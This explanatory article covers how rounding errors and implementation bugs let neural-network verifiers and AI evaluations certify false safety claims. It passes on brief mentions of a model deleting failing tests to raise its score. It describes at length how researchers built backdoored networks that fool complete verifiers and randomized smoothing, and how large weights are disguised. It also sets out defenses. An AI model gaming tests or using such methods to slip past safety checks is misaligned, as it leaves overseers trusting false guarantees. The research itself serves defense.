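# Bugs in the verifiers and evaluators that AI safety guarantees rely on

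## What has to be trusted before a safety claim about an AI system can be believed?

A safety claim about an AI system is a claim that the system will not do a particular harmful or mistaken thing. For example, the claim might be that a network that advises pilots will never report "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, or that a language model cannot break into a company's computers unaided. Engineers can't check such a claim by reading the neural network, because it is a very long list of numbers, so they use other software that either tries to prove the claim or measures how the system behaves.

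A verifier is a program that tries to prove a claim for every input in an exactly described set. An evaluation measures a system only on the cases that somebody tried, by giving it tasks, grading the results and adding up the grades. If a system fails none of 300 independent trials, and the trials resemble the conditions of use, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That is weaker than a proof, but in practice it is the only kind of support available for the large language models behind today's chatbots and agents. Both kinds of support depend on the software that did the checking, which can have bugs.

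### The verification problem

Verification starts from a specification, the precise statement of the property to be proved. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the whole problem in one line. A network takes an input x and returns a list of numbers. Someone chooses a region C of inputs, and a function h that turns the network's response to x into a single number, positive when the response is acceptable. The verifier then has to prove:

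for all x in C, h(x) > 0.

Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It gives each of the ten digits a score, and the highest score decides the label. Let x₀ be a picture of a 7, and let C contain every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε = 0.01 (in symbols, ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε). Let h(x) be the score for 7 minus the highest of the other nine scores. If h(x) is above zero for every image in C, no change within this limit can alter the label. This is a robustness property, the most common test case in the field. Checking the images one by one is infeasible because, even with only 256 levels of brightness per pixel, C can hold about 10⁵⁴⁸ images.

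Other specifications come from the job the network does. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the field's oldest benchmark, the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Its network takes five measurements of two aircraft and returns one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it, including the "clear of conflict" rule above. Here C is a box of distances, angles and speeds.

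A counterexample is an input in C that violates the specification, so that h(x) ≤ 0. Verifiers usually check whether such an input exists, and their two verdicts take their names from logic. SAT, for "satisfiable", means that a counterexample exists, so it is the unfavorable verdict, which confuses most newcomers. UNSAT means that none exists and the property is proved.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property it is given. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because one that answers "unknown" to every question is still sound.

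### Exact solvers and bound propagation

Most of a neural network is weighted sums, which are easy to reason about. The activation functions between them are harder. The most common is the ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Exact solvers work through these cases. Once a solver fixes the case for every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods for linear constraints can complete the verification.

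*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to do by hand. The network computes x₁ − x₂, applies a ReLU, multiplies by −2, and applies a second ReLU to get the output y. The question is whether any input with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1 gives a y between 0.25 and 0.5. The first ReLU's zero case requires x₁ − x₂ to be at most 0, which is impossible because its minimum is 2 − 1 = 1. If the first ReLU passes its input through, the second receives −2 or less. The second ReLU's zero case gives y = 0, which is too small, and its other case requires an input of at least 0, which is impossible here. Every branch ends in a contradiction, so the verdict is UNSAT.

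Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Exact solvers are complete, meaning they can decide any such property given enough time, but they do not scale to large networks.

Bound propagation avoids splitting into cases by pushing ranges through the network in a single pass. In the same example, x₁ − x₂ lies between 1 and 4, multiplying by −2 gives a range from −8 to −2, and the last ReLU turns that whole range into 0. However, the computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. If a network returns ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 1, so the combined range runs from −1 to 2, although the true output always lies between 0 and 1. If the specification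 requires an output above −0.5, the property holds, but these bounds cannot prove it. *FAME* (2026) describes this result as a "don't know" state. The method is sound because its ranges always enclose the true values, but incomplete because they may also include values that never occur.

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem on one ReLU and tries again. In the last example, the half with x ≥ 0 gives x − x = 0 and the other half gives −x, which is at least 0, so the verifier proves the property on both halves. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) traces a run with the opposite result. The bounding step returns a margin, which is positive if it has proved the property. On the whole problem the margin is −2.1, but the accompanying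 counterexample is spurious. The verifier splits the problem, fails on both halves for the same reason, and splits each again. Two of the four quarters pass with a margin of 0.4, one yields another spurious counterexample at −0.3, and the last yields a real one at −1.4, so the verifier stops and reports that the property is false.

According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers work this way. An UNSAT verdict requires every branch to close. Completeness brings its own risk because exact methods rely on complex external solvers, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that the heuristics inside those solvers may break soundness. Rounding error in the arithmetic can also break it.

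### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has more parts and less theory behind it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines useful terms for these parts. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The environment is whatever the system acts on, such as a folder of code or a simulated shop. The evaluation harness is the code that sets up tasks, runs the system on them and collects the results. The grader determines whether an answer counts as a success, and it may be a script, another model with a marking scheme, or a person.

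One of the guide's examples asks an agent to repair a program that lets people log in with an empty password. The grader's tests submit an empty password and a missing one, and check that the program rejects both. A repair that rejected these two but accepted a single space would pass. Graders also differ in what they check. An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

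The results of many trials then have to be combined into one number, and the choice of formula can matter more than the model. For an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, the chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) is 98%, while the chance of three successes out of three (pass^3) is 42%. Pass@3 is the relevant measure if the worry is that an attacker needs only one success, and pass^3 is the relevant one for a customer who depends on the agent every day.

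### Two directions of error

A tool gives false assurance when it reports safety that is not there, and a false alarm when it reports a violation that does not exist. False assurance is the dangerous error. *FAME* calls it a "false positive", but in virus scanning that term means a false alarm, so "false assurance" and "false alarm" are clearer. An incomplete verifier that answers "unknown" makes neither error.

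People who build verifiers treat a wrong proof as a worse error than a false alarm. *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) describes the scoring of SV-COMP, a competition for tools that verify ordinary programs. A tool earns 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly found violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so one wrong proof cancels the points from sixteen correct ones.

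The claim being made determines whether an evaluation score is dangerous when it is too high or when it is too low. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists common problems that cause each error. A misconfigured server can lower the score by degrading the model in ways that aggregate scores hide, and a model can raise its score by deleting the tests that fail. The degraded server gives false assurance that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, while the deleted tests give false assurance that a model repairs code reliably.

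False assurances of safety, the errors that matter most for safety, are also harder to catch than false alarms because they leave less evidence to check. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, without trusting the verifier that found it or knowing how it works. As Isac and colleagues point out, an UNSAT verdict typically comes with no such witness. The search behind it may have closed thousands of branches, and one wrongly closed branch is enough to make the verdict false. Repeating the search with the same program repeats the same bug. Evaluations have a similar problem. A transcript of a successful attack shows that the model can attack, whereas a hundred failures may show only that the prompts were poor or a tool was broken.

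### The trusted computing base

Computer security faced this problem in the 1970s. Operating systems that held secrets had too much code for anyone to examine in full, so designers asked how much of it had to be right. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, used the term "trusted computing base" for all of an operating system's access control mechanisms, which decide who may read or change what. If these mechanisms are correct, faults elsewhere in the system cannot violate the access policy. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) made the idea a standard. Its trusted computing base includes hardware, firmware and software, and the design must ensure that nothing outside the base needs to be trusted. The base should also be as simple as possible, because confidence in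 it falls as the amount of code grows.

A component is "trusted" here, and belongs to the base, if its failure would break the protection, regardless of its quality.

The trusted computing base of an AI safety claim consists of every component whose failure could make an accepted claim false without anyone noticing, from the verifier or grader down to the processor. Some large pieces of a verifier fall outside it, though. Many verifiers begin with a quick attack that searches for counterexamples before the slower proof. If the attack misses one, the proof step still has to deal with it, and if it reports a bogus one, running the network once exposes the mistake. The order in which a verifier visits branches is also outside the base. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that visits the most suspicious branches first, which speeds up some verification by as much as 80 times. A bad ordering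 wastes time but cannot make a false property pass, provided that the code still visits every branch. The code that ensures this is therefore part of the base.

### Wrong specification, wrong method, wrong implementation

Nibaldi wanted a proof in three steps, showing that the formal specification upholds a mathematical model of the security policy, that the program matches the specification, and that the machine code matches the program. These steps would not show whether the policy was the right one. For evaluations, the International Network similarly distinguishes between the construct (what the evaluators want to measure), the protocol (the procedure for measuring it) and the evaluation code.

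If the specification is wrong, the tool checks a different property from the one intended. Cordeiro and colleagues show how easily this happens in VNN-LIB, the standard format for neural network properties. The format accepts only the negation of the desired property, which the writer has to work out by hand, and a one-line robustness property can grow into a couple of thousand lines. The format has no formally defined meaning to check those lines against. The equivalent mistake in evaluation is to measure what a machine can easily score instead of the ability that matters.

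A wrong method would give wrong answers even if it were programmed perfectly. An evaluator makes this mistake by tuning prompts on the same items used for the final score, which the International Network ranks among the most common and consequential mistakes. In verification, the mistake could be a formula whose bounds on an activation function do not always enclose the true values. A method that is sound for real numbers but runs in rounded arithmetic could count as either this fault or the third.

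A wrong implementation is a bug in code that was supposed to carry out a correct method. Zhou and colleagues note that a verifier can be sound in theory but unsound in practice because of errors in its code. Reviewers can check the specification and the published algorithm and find nothing wrong with either. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks for AI agents. The instructions told the agent to list drugs as SMILES strings, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searched for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an answer that followed the instructions would not match. Annotators and subject experts had reviewed the benchmark several times without noticing the error.

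## How can rounding error make a verifier certify a false claim?

Verifiers usually prove claims about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of each operation to fit. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding happens both in the network when it runs and in the verifier while it computes its proof. Rounding in either place can make a certified claim false.

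### A sum that loses a 1

The single-precision format, in which most of the networks below run, has 32 bits per number. One holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (which sets the scale), and 23 hold the digits. The leading binary digit is normally 1 and needs no storage, so the format has 24 significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. Just above that, only every second whole number fits, so the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back down to 2²⁴. As a result,

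(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision.

Double precision has 53 significant bits and gives the correct answer, 1, but the same error occurs at 2⁵³. The order of the steps also matters, because (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

Errors like this are usually far too small to change a label. They matter when the margin h(x), the gap between the winning score and the runner-up, is also very small. Suppose the two highest scores are 10.00000001 and 10. In real arithmetic, the first class wins. But single-precision numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart, so the computer stores both scores as exactly 10, and errors from earlier layers can decide the label. A verifier only has to show that the margin is above zero, so it certifies a margin of 0.00000001 just as it would a margin of 5.

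### Searching for proofs with almost no margin

Researchers had already seen verifiers give occasional wrong results on large benchmarks, but Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to exploit rounding error systematically to produce them, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

They targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier. It translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers (here, 0 or 1 for the two cases of a ReLU). The commercial solver Gurobi then finds the smallest margin in the allowed region. If that minimum is positive, MIPVerify reports the network as robust. Gurobi calculates in double-precision floating point.

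Jia and Rinard trained two small networks to resist attacks, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and the other on CIFAR10 (small color photographs in ten classes). MIPVerify could prove robustness for 94.63% of the MNIST images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and for 44.73% of the CIFAR10 images when the limit was 2/255.

They then looked for images where the proved margin was smaller than the numerical noise. They started with a test image that MIPVerify had proved robust and dimmed it to a brightness where the verifier still reported robustness, but less than 10⁻⁷ above one where it did not. Next they used the verifier to find the input with the smallest margin in the region around this dimmed image. According to MIPVerify, that input still had the right label, but only just. Finally they added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of it, kept each change that lowered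 the margin, and repeated this for up to 1,000 rounds. They counted the result as a counterexample only if it stayed within the permitted distance in both single and double precision, which ruled out successes caused by errors in measuring the distance.

The code that runs the network also rounds, and different implementations round differently. Jia and Rinard therefore tested five implementations of the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. All five are available in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and would compute the same function in exact arithmetic. Testing each implementation on 32 images from each of two datasets gave 320 cases, and the search found a counterexample to a "proved" claim in 82 of them.

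| How the computer runs the convolutions | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 counterexamples. The search failed mainly when the solver ran out of time before getting close enough to the boundary, or when the verifier's arithmetic differed too much from the network's. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting input had a margin below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the running code. In 18 of those cases, the input from the verifier already had the wrong label before any perturbation.

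Jia and Rinard moved every image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the figure of 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary use. It shows that an attacker who can choose the inputs but cannot modify the network can find cases where the proof is false.

### Why a looser verifier is harder to break

Incomplete verifiers have some accidental protection against rounding error. Their bounds are wider than the true range of outputs, so they tend not to prove the close cases where rounding could change the answer. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier that works by bound propagation, on the same MNIST images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 originals and none of the dimmed versions, while MIPVerify certified all 64.

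Making CROWN fail required a network built for the purpose. Its last hidden neuron, u, is a ReLU, and the two output scores are u and the constant 10⁻⁷. The neuron's bias (the constant it adds to its inputs) is set to the highest value that would keep u at 0 for every allowed input in real arithmetic. CROWN proved that u stays at 0, so the second class always wins by 10⁻⁷.

Verifiers commonly save time by merging consecutive layers whose ReLUs are always active, multiplying their weights together in advance. When the network runs, it computes the layers one at a time, so its rounding errors differ from the verifier's. Jia and Rinard found inputs for which these errors pushed u above 10⁻⁷ and flipped the label in all five implementations.

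A score difference of 10⁻⁷ would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network. The designer can hide it by multiplying the final scores by 10⁷, which also multiplies the error, and can spread that factor over several layers. This attack requires control of the weights, which is realistic when a company submits its own network for approval.

### A backdoor that the solver cannot see

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues also attacked MIPVerify, but they targeted the arithmetic inside its solver. They used their control of the network's weights to make the verifier's answer badly wrong.

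Their network contains a neuron that, for some inputs, has to add ω, −ω and 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver rearranges the problem using its own heuristics, which are usually secret in commercial products. If it adds the 1 to ω before subtracting ω, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0, as in the sum with 2²⁴. The verifier then concludes that the neuron can never switch on, although it does in the running network. Solvers of this kind also accept constraints that are violated by less than a preset tolerance, but Zombori and colleagues trace the wrong conclusion here to rounding and the order of addition.

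They tested 500 values of another parameter with 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, on three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK). All three gave the wrong answer every time. Such large weights are easy to spot, so the researchers also split ω into a product of ordinary weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight is only about 2 when ω is 2⁵⁴. At that setting, all three solvers gave the wrong answer on between 92% and 99% of the disguised networks, and for every larger ω they did so on all of them.

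Zombori and colleagues built the neuron into an existing MNIST classifier as a hidden switch. The network behaves normally unless the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, in which case it changes each predicted digit to the next one. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so an attacker allowed to change pixels by 0.1 can always flip the label, and a correct verifier would report that 100% of the test images are vulnerable. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor. It was wrong about almost the whole test set, whereas Jia and Rinard's counterexamples were mistakes at the very edge of a region.

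As a defense, Zombori and colleagues proposed randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion before verifying. Changes this small have little effect on trained networks, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. But ω and −ω no longer cancel exactly, so the result no longer depends on whether the 1 is lost to rounding. In about half of the trials, this permanently disabled the backdoor. In one trial where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify exposed it for 98.3% of the test images. The defense works against this trick, but the researchers expect that others exist.

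### Ordinary images and unmodified networks

The early attacks relied on dimmed images or specially built networks. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unaltered test images instead. They moved an image toward the nearest decision boundary and stopped as soon as the label changed. Then they asked a verifier whether the network was robust up to exactly that distance, and the correct answer was always no.

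A Gurobi-based verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 such images (15.8%) on a conventionally trained MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. It wrongly certified 60.8% on a network whose hidden weights were all positive, which makes the network easier to attack. β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images, although that test used a network with a single hidden neuron.

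These rates depend on how the distance is measured. Jin and colleagues computed it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so some of their counterexamples may lie slightly outside the certified region. For linear classifiers, they also ran a stricter test that counted an attack only if the true distance was certain to be within the limit. The highest success rate on MNIST dropped from 23.24% to 0.16%. That is still above the 0% that a sound certificate guarantees, but the drop suggests that much of the effect in the looser test came from errors in measuring the distance.

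### Randomized smoothing

Exact verifiers are too slow for large image classifiers. Randomized smoothing replaces the proof with a statistical certificate. It takes any classifier, adds random noise to the image many times, and uses the majority label as the answer. If the winning label has probability p under normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, a theorem guarantees that the majority label stays the same within a distance of

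r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.994, the radius is 1.26. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the usual procedure estimates a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies and accepts a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong.

The theorem holds for any classifier because two nearby images produce overlapping distributions of noisy copies, so a classifier given only a noisy copy cannot identify the original image with certainty. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that rounding often makes this identification possible.

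Their demonstration uses a classifier that takes only a few lines of code. It receives a number x, subtracts a = 210/255, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly x. In real arithmetic, the result always equals x. In floating-point arithmetic, it equals x nearly every time when x is a plus noise, but only 46% of the time when x is 0 plus noise. The majority label is therefore 1 at a and 0 at zero. These points are 0.82 apart, yet the procedure certifies that the label is constant within a radius of 1.26 around a. With the statistical bound practitioners normally use, the certified radius is 1.9.

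The effect grows with the number of pixels. For a single pixel, Voráček and Hein could often find a change of at most 2/255 that left a noisy value of the original with at most a 99% chance of also being a possible noisy value of the changed pixel. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image are changed this way, that chance falls to at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. The theorem needs the noisy versions of the two images to overlap, and they hardly do. Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that received certificates of radius 3 on each of 1,000 test images, although every image had a counterexample within distance 1. They compare the danger to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers detected the laboratory test and passed it with fake values.

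Their repair treats the noisy image as a grid of whole-number brightness levels. It calculates the probability of each level to high precision in advance, then draws the levels directly using random integers, so it never adds noise in floating-point arithmetic. The classifier receives only values from this grid, which removes the rounding pattern that revealed the original image. In the small example, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of 0.6.

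The repair adds little running time if the same noise is reused for all images. Certifying a CIFAR10 image then took 9.87 seconds with the repair and 9.82 without it. When the noise was not reused, the repaired procedure took 31.7 seconds. The repair changed the share of images certified at each radius by at most 0.4 percentage points. Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between the old certificates and the sound ones on the ordinary classifiers they tested. The fault mattered only for a classifier designed to exploit it, but the old procedure cannot detect such a classifier.

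### Why a safety margin is not enough

Claiming slightly less than the verifier proves does not solve the problem, according to Jia and Rinard. If a verifier proves robustness for a distance of 0.1 and the user claims only 0.09999, the claim can still be false because nothing limits the rounding error to 0.00001. The size of the error depends on the network, and the network's designer can enlarge it, as Jia and Rinard show with their multiplication by 10⁷.

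Jin and colleagues likewise argue that subtracting a small constant from a certified radius does not guarantee that the result is safe. They constructed a linear classifier for which the rounding error in the radius reaches about 1,000. The relative error is minute, because the radius is around 3 × 10¹⁶, but the absolute error is larger than any small fixed allowance. A margin is only safe if someone has proved that it is larger than the error in that particular case.

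### Directed rounding

Directed rounding provides such a proof. The computer stores a lower and an upper limit for every quantity, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 becomes the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which is imprecise but contains the right answer, 1. If every step of a certificate's calculation works this way, the lower end of the final interval is a safe value to report. When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of their random linear classifiers this way, the success rate of their attack fell from about 50% to 0%.

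Directed rounding suits bound propagation, which already works with lower and upper limits. A complete verifier is harder to convert because both the solver and the code that prepares the problem for it have to round safely. The verifier also has to account for rounding in the network it is checking. Jia and Rinard warn that this makes the guarantee specific to one implementation, so switching to the Winograd algorithm or to a chip with lower precision can invalidate it.

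### Exact arithmetic

A solver can avoid rounding by calculating with ratios of whole numbers. In 2020, Jia and Rinard doubted that this would be fast enough, and noted that the code that prepares the problem for the solver would also have to be exact. Their more basic objection was that an exact proof describes a network computed with exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that could run a network that way.

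Murray's experiments confirm that objection. He tested a certifier that he and two colleagues had published in 2025. It calculates in exact fractions, and its code has been formally verified. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin at an image is greater than L × ε, no change of size ε can reduce it to zero. The certifier's arithmetic has no rounding error, but the network's does.

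Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers running in single precision, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. He found none at the distances people use, such as 0.3 for MNIST. He then altered the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But in floating-point arithmetic, adding such a large number to a small one loses the small number's low-order digits, and the error grows by about six orders of magnitude.

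The exact certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them at the standard distance. For the altered CIFAR10 network, he found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9% of the total. The true counts may be higher, because his search can miss counterexamples. Voráček and Hein had expected rounding errors in this kind of network to stay very small, because its Lipschitz constant is small by design. Murray's alteration makes the errors larger by adding a constant to a neuron, which does not affect the Lipschitz constant.

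Another option is to restrict the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, the computer can remove the error completely by rounding each result to the nearest permitted value. Jia and Rinard say that verifiers can already handle binarized networks, an extreme version of this, both soundly and completely. But the developer has to train a different kind of network, and researchers know less about how to make such networks robust.

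### What floating-point soundness costs in 2026

Most verifiers still assume real arithmetic, the assumption that the attacks of 2020 to 2022 exploited. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV as tools that assume it both for the network and for their own calculations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of these were among the six highest-placed tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point and uses Gurobi for some benchmarks.

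PyRAT, a French tool that came third, is an exception. Its developers claim floating-point soundness in the competition report, but only for proofs computed on an ordinary processor (CPU). PyRAT can also use a graphics card to handle larger networks, and the team chose a machine with one for the competition.

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, accounts for rounding in the network as well as in its own calculations. Murray measured how this affects verification using GPUPoly, the version of ERAN that runs on graphics cards. In double precision, GPUPoly verified the same images as it would have in real arithmetic. In single precision, it still verified 90% of the MNIST images, but on four other image classifiers the share of images it verified fell from between 41% and 74% to 0.02% or less. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding to each multiplication, and in a deep network these allowances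 compound until the bounds are too wide to prove anything.

Murray's new certifier adds the allowance only once, at the end. It calculates how far rounding could move the network's margin anywhere in the region, and requires the margin to exceed L × ε plus that amount. It rejected every false certificate from his earlier experiments. The share of certified images fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on the MNIST network and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR10. Measuring the CIFAR10 network's actual rounding errors in double precision beforehand raised its share to 32.95%. Checking an image takes a few milliseconds. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that has no such proof.

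A third approach treats the network as a program. Researchers translate it into C and give it to general-purpose program verifiers, which can model each floating-point operation exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 tasks. In the basic setup, without added models of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 and raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo gave 10 false proofs, so modeling the arithmetic exactly did not protect its users from other errors in the tool. The largest network in the collection has about 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest network Murray certified.

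None of these methods yet works well for the low-precision formats that make networks more efficient to run. In half precision, which uses 16 bits per number, neither Murray's certifier nor his adapted version of GPUPoly could certify a single image.

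## Does a proof about the model on paper hold for the model that is run?

A verifier usually receives a network as a file of layers and weights. The file does not specify the order for adding the numbers within a layer, because the order makes no difference in real arithmetic. But it can change the result in floating-point arithmetic, so the same file can give different outputs on different machines, and sometimes on the same machine between runs.

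Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-valued network, and practically sound if they always contain the output of the deployed network. They argue that the leading verifiers are at best theoretically sound.

### The deployed network

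Let f(x; θ) be the real-valued network with weights θ. Szász and colleagues write r(x; θ, E) for the same network running in a deployment environment E, which covers the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware, the libraries and the order of operations. If the order can vary between runs, r(x; θ, E) is a set, containing every output that has some chance of occurring. Suppose the outputs are margins, meaning the score of the right label minus each of the other scores. The verifier then has to prove:

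for all x in C and all z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0.

In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. If an environment may use either order, the set of possible outputs is {0, 1}. A verifier's bound of exactly 1 is correct for the real-valued sum, but it excludes the 0 that the deployed sum can produce.

The order of addition varies because graphics cards split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a card with two processing units that has to add up rows of four numbers. Given one row, the card splits it between the units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). Given four rows, it has enough work for both units without splitting, so it adds each row from left to right. The result for one row can therefore depend on how many other rows the card is processing. Some operations also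 combine partial sums in whatever order they finish, which can change between identical runs. Cordeiro and colleagues add that software may switch between convolution algorithms or merge layers while the network is running. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not specify these choices, so a counterexample may hold in the competition's reference runtime and fail elsewhere.

### When interval arithmetic bounds the deployed value

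Szász and colleagues analyze the simplest case, a sum of constants. They prove that if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed computer, interval arithmetic with directed rounding gives an interval containing both the real sum and the floating-point sum. Such a verifier is therefore practically sound for these sums. The proof takes each addition in turn and shows that if the intervals for two parts contain the computer's values for those parts, the interval for their sum contains the computer's result.

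If the verifier adds numbers in a different order from the computer running the model, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the numbers are 1, 1 and 2²⁴, in single precision. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ does not round, so its interval contains only 2²⁴ + 2. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and adds each 1 separately rounds back to 2²⁴ both times, and that result is outside the interval.

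The verifier could cover every order by computing only the ones that give the lowest and highest totals, but no simple rule finds them. Sorting from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest total. With 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, the running total in that order is rounded up at each step and ends at 2²⁴ + 6, while adding the small numbers first gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard.

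For a plain sum, bound-propagation methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic, so they have the same weakness. The verifiers in ERAN widen their intervals to allow for rounding in the network, but the widened interval can still exclude the computed result. For example, a computer adding nine 1s and one 2²⁴ can lose all nine 1s to rounding and return 2²⁴, which is below the interval's lower bound.

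Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help either, because the discrepancy arises when the network runs. In the first example, an exact verifier would compute 2²⁴ + 2, while the computer running the network could still return 2²⁴.

### Networks that respond to their environment

To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on where they run. Each contains a neuron that adds up fixed constants, chosen so that the rounded total depends on the number format or the order of the additions. The total switches on or off a hidden mechanism that changes the predicted digit. This mechanism needs no special input, unlike the backdoor of Zombori and colleagues, which needed a bright pixel in the corner.

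The researchers added these switches to an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. When the environment triggered the switch, accuracy fell to 0.11%. They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments on one computer, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of hardware (processor and graphics card) and two batch sizes (one image or ten). They then used eight verifiers in ten setups to check whether the networks' classifications of the first 100 test images would hold under pixel changes of up to 0.1. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of these images.

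| What triggers the switch | Environments that triggered it | Verifier setups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The setups that missed a switch certified 94 to 97 of the 100 images, about as many as they did for the unmodified classifier. The four setups that caught the harder version all belong to ERAN. Szász and colleagues attribute those catches to luck, because they had already proved that ERAN's method offers no guarantee.

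Ordinary testing could also miss the switch if the developer tested only in batches. In PyTorch on the graphics card, the easy version had an accuracy of 98.11% when it received ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it received one.

The hardest version is weaker evidence because it never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so a verifier that limited its claims to those environments would have been right to certify it. Szász and colleagues reply that the possible orders in a complex environment are so hard to list that a verifier should be prepared for all of them. The number-format result does not depend on this argument. Nine of the ten setups did their calculations in 64-bit numbers, but PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning libraries, use 32-bit numbers by default.

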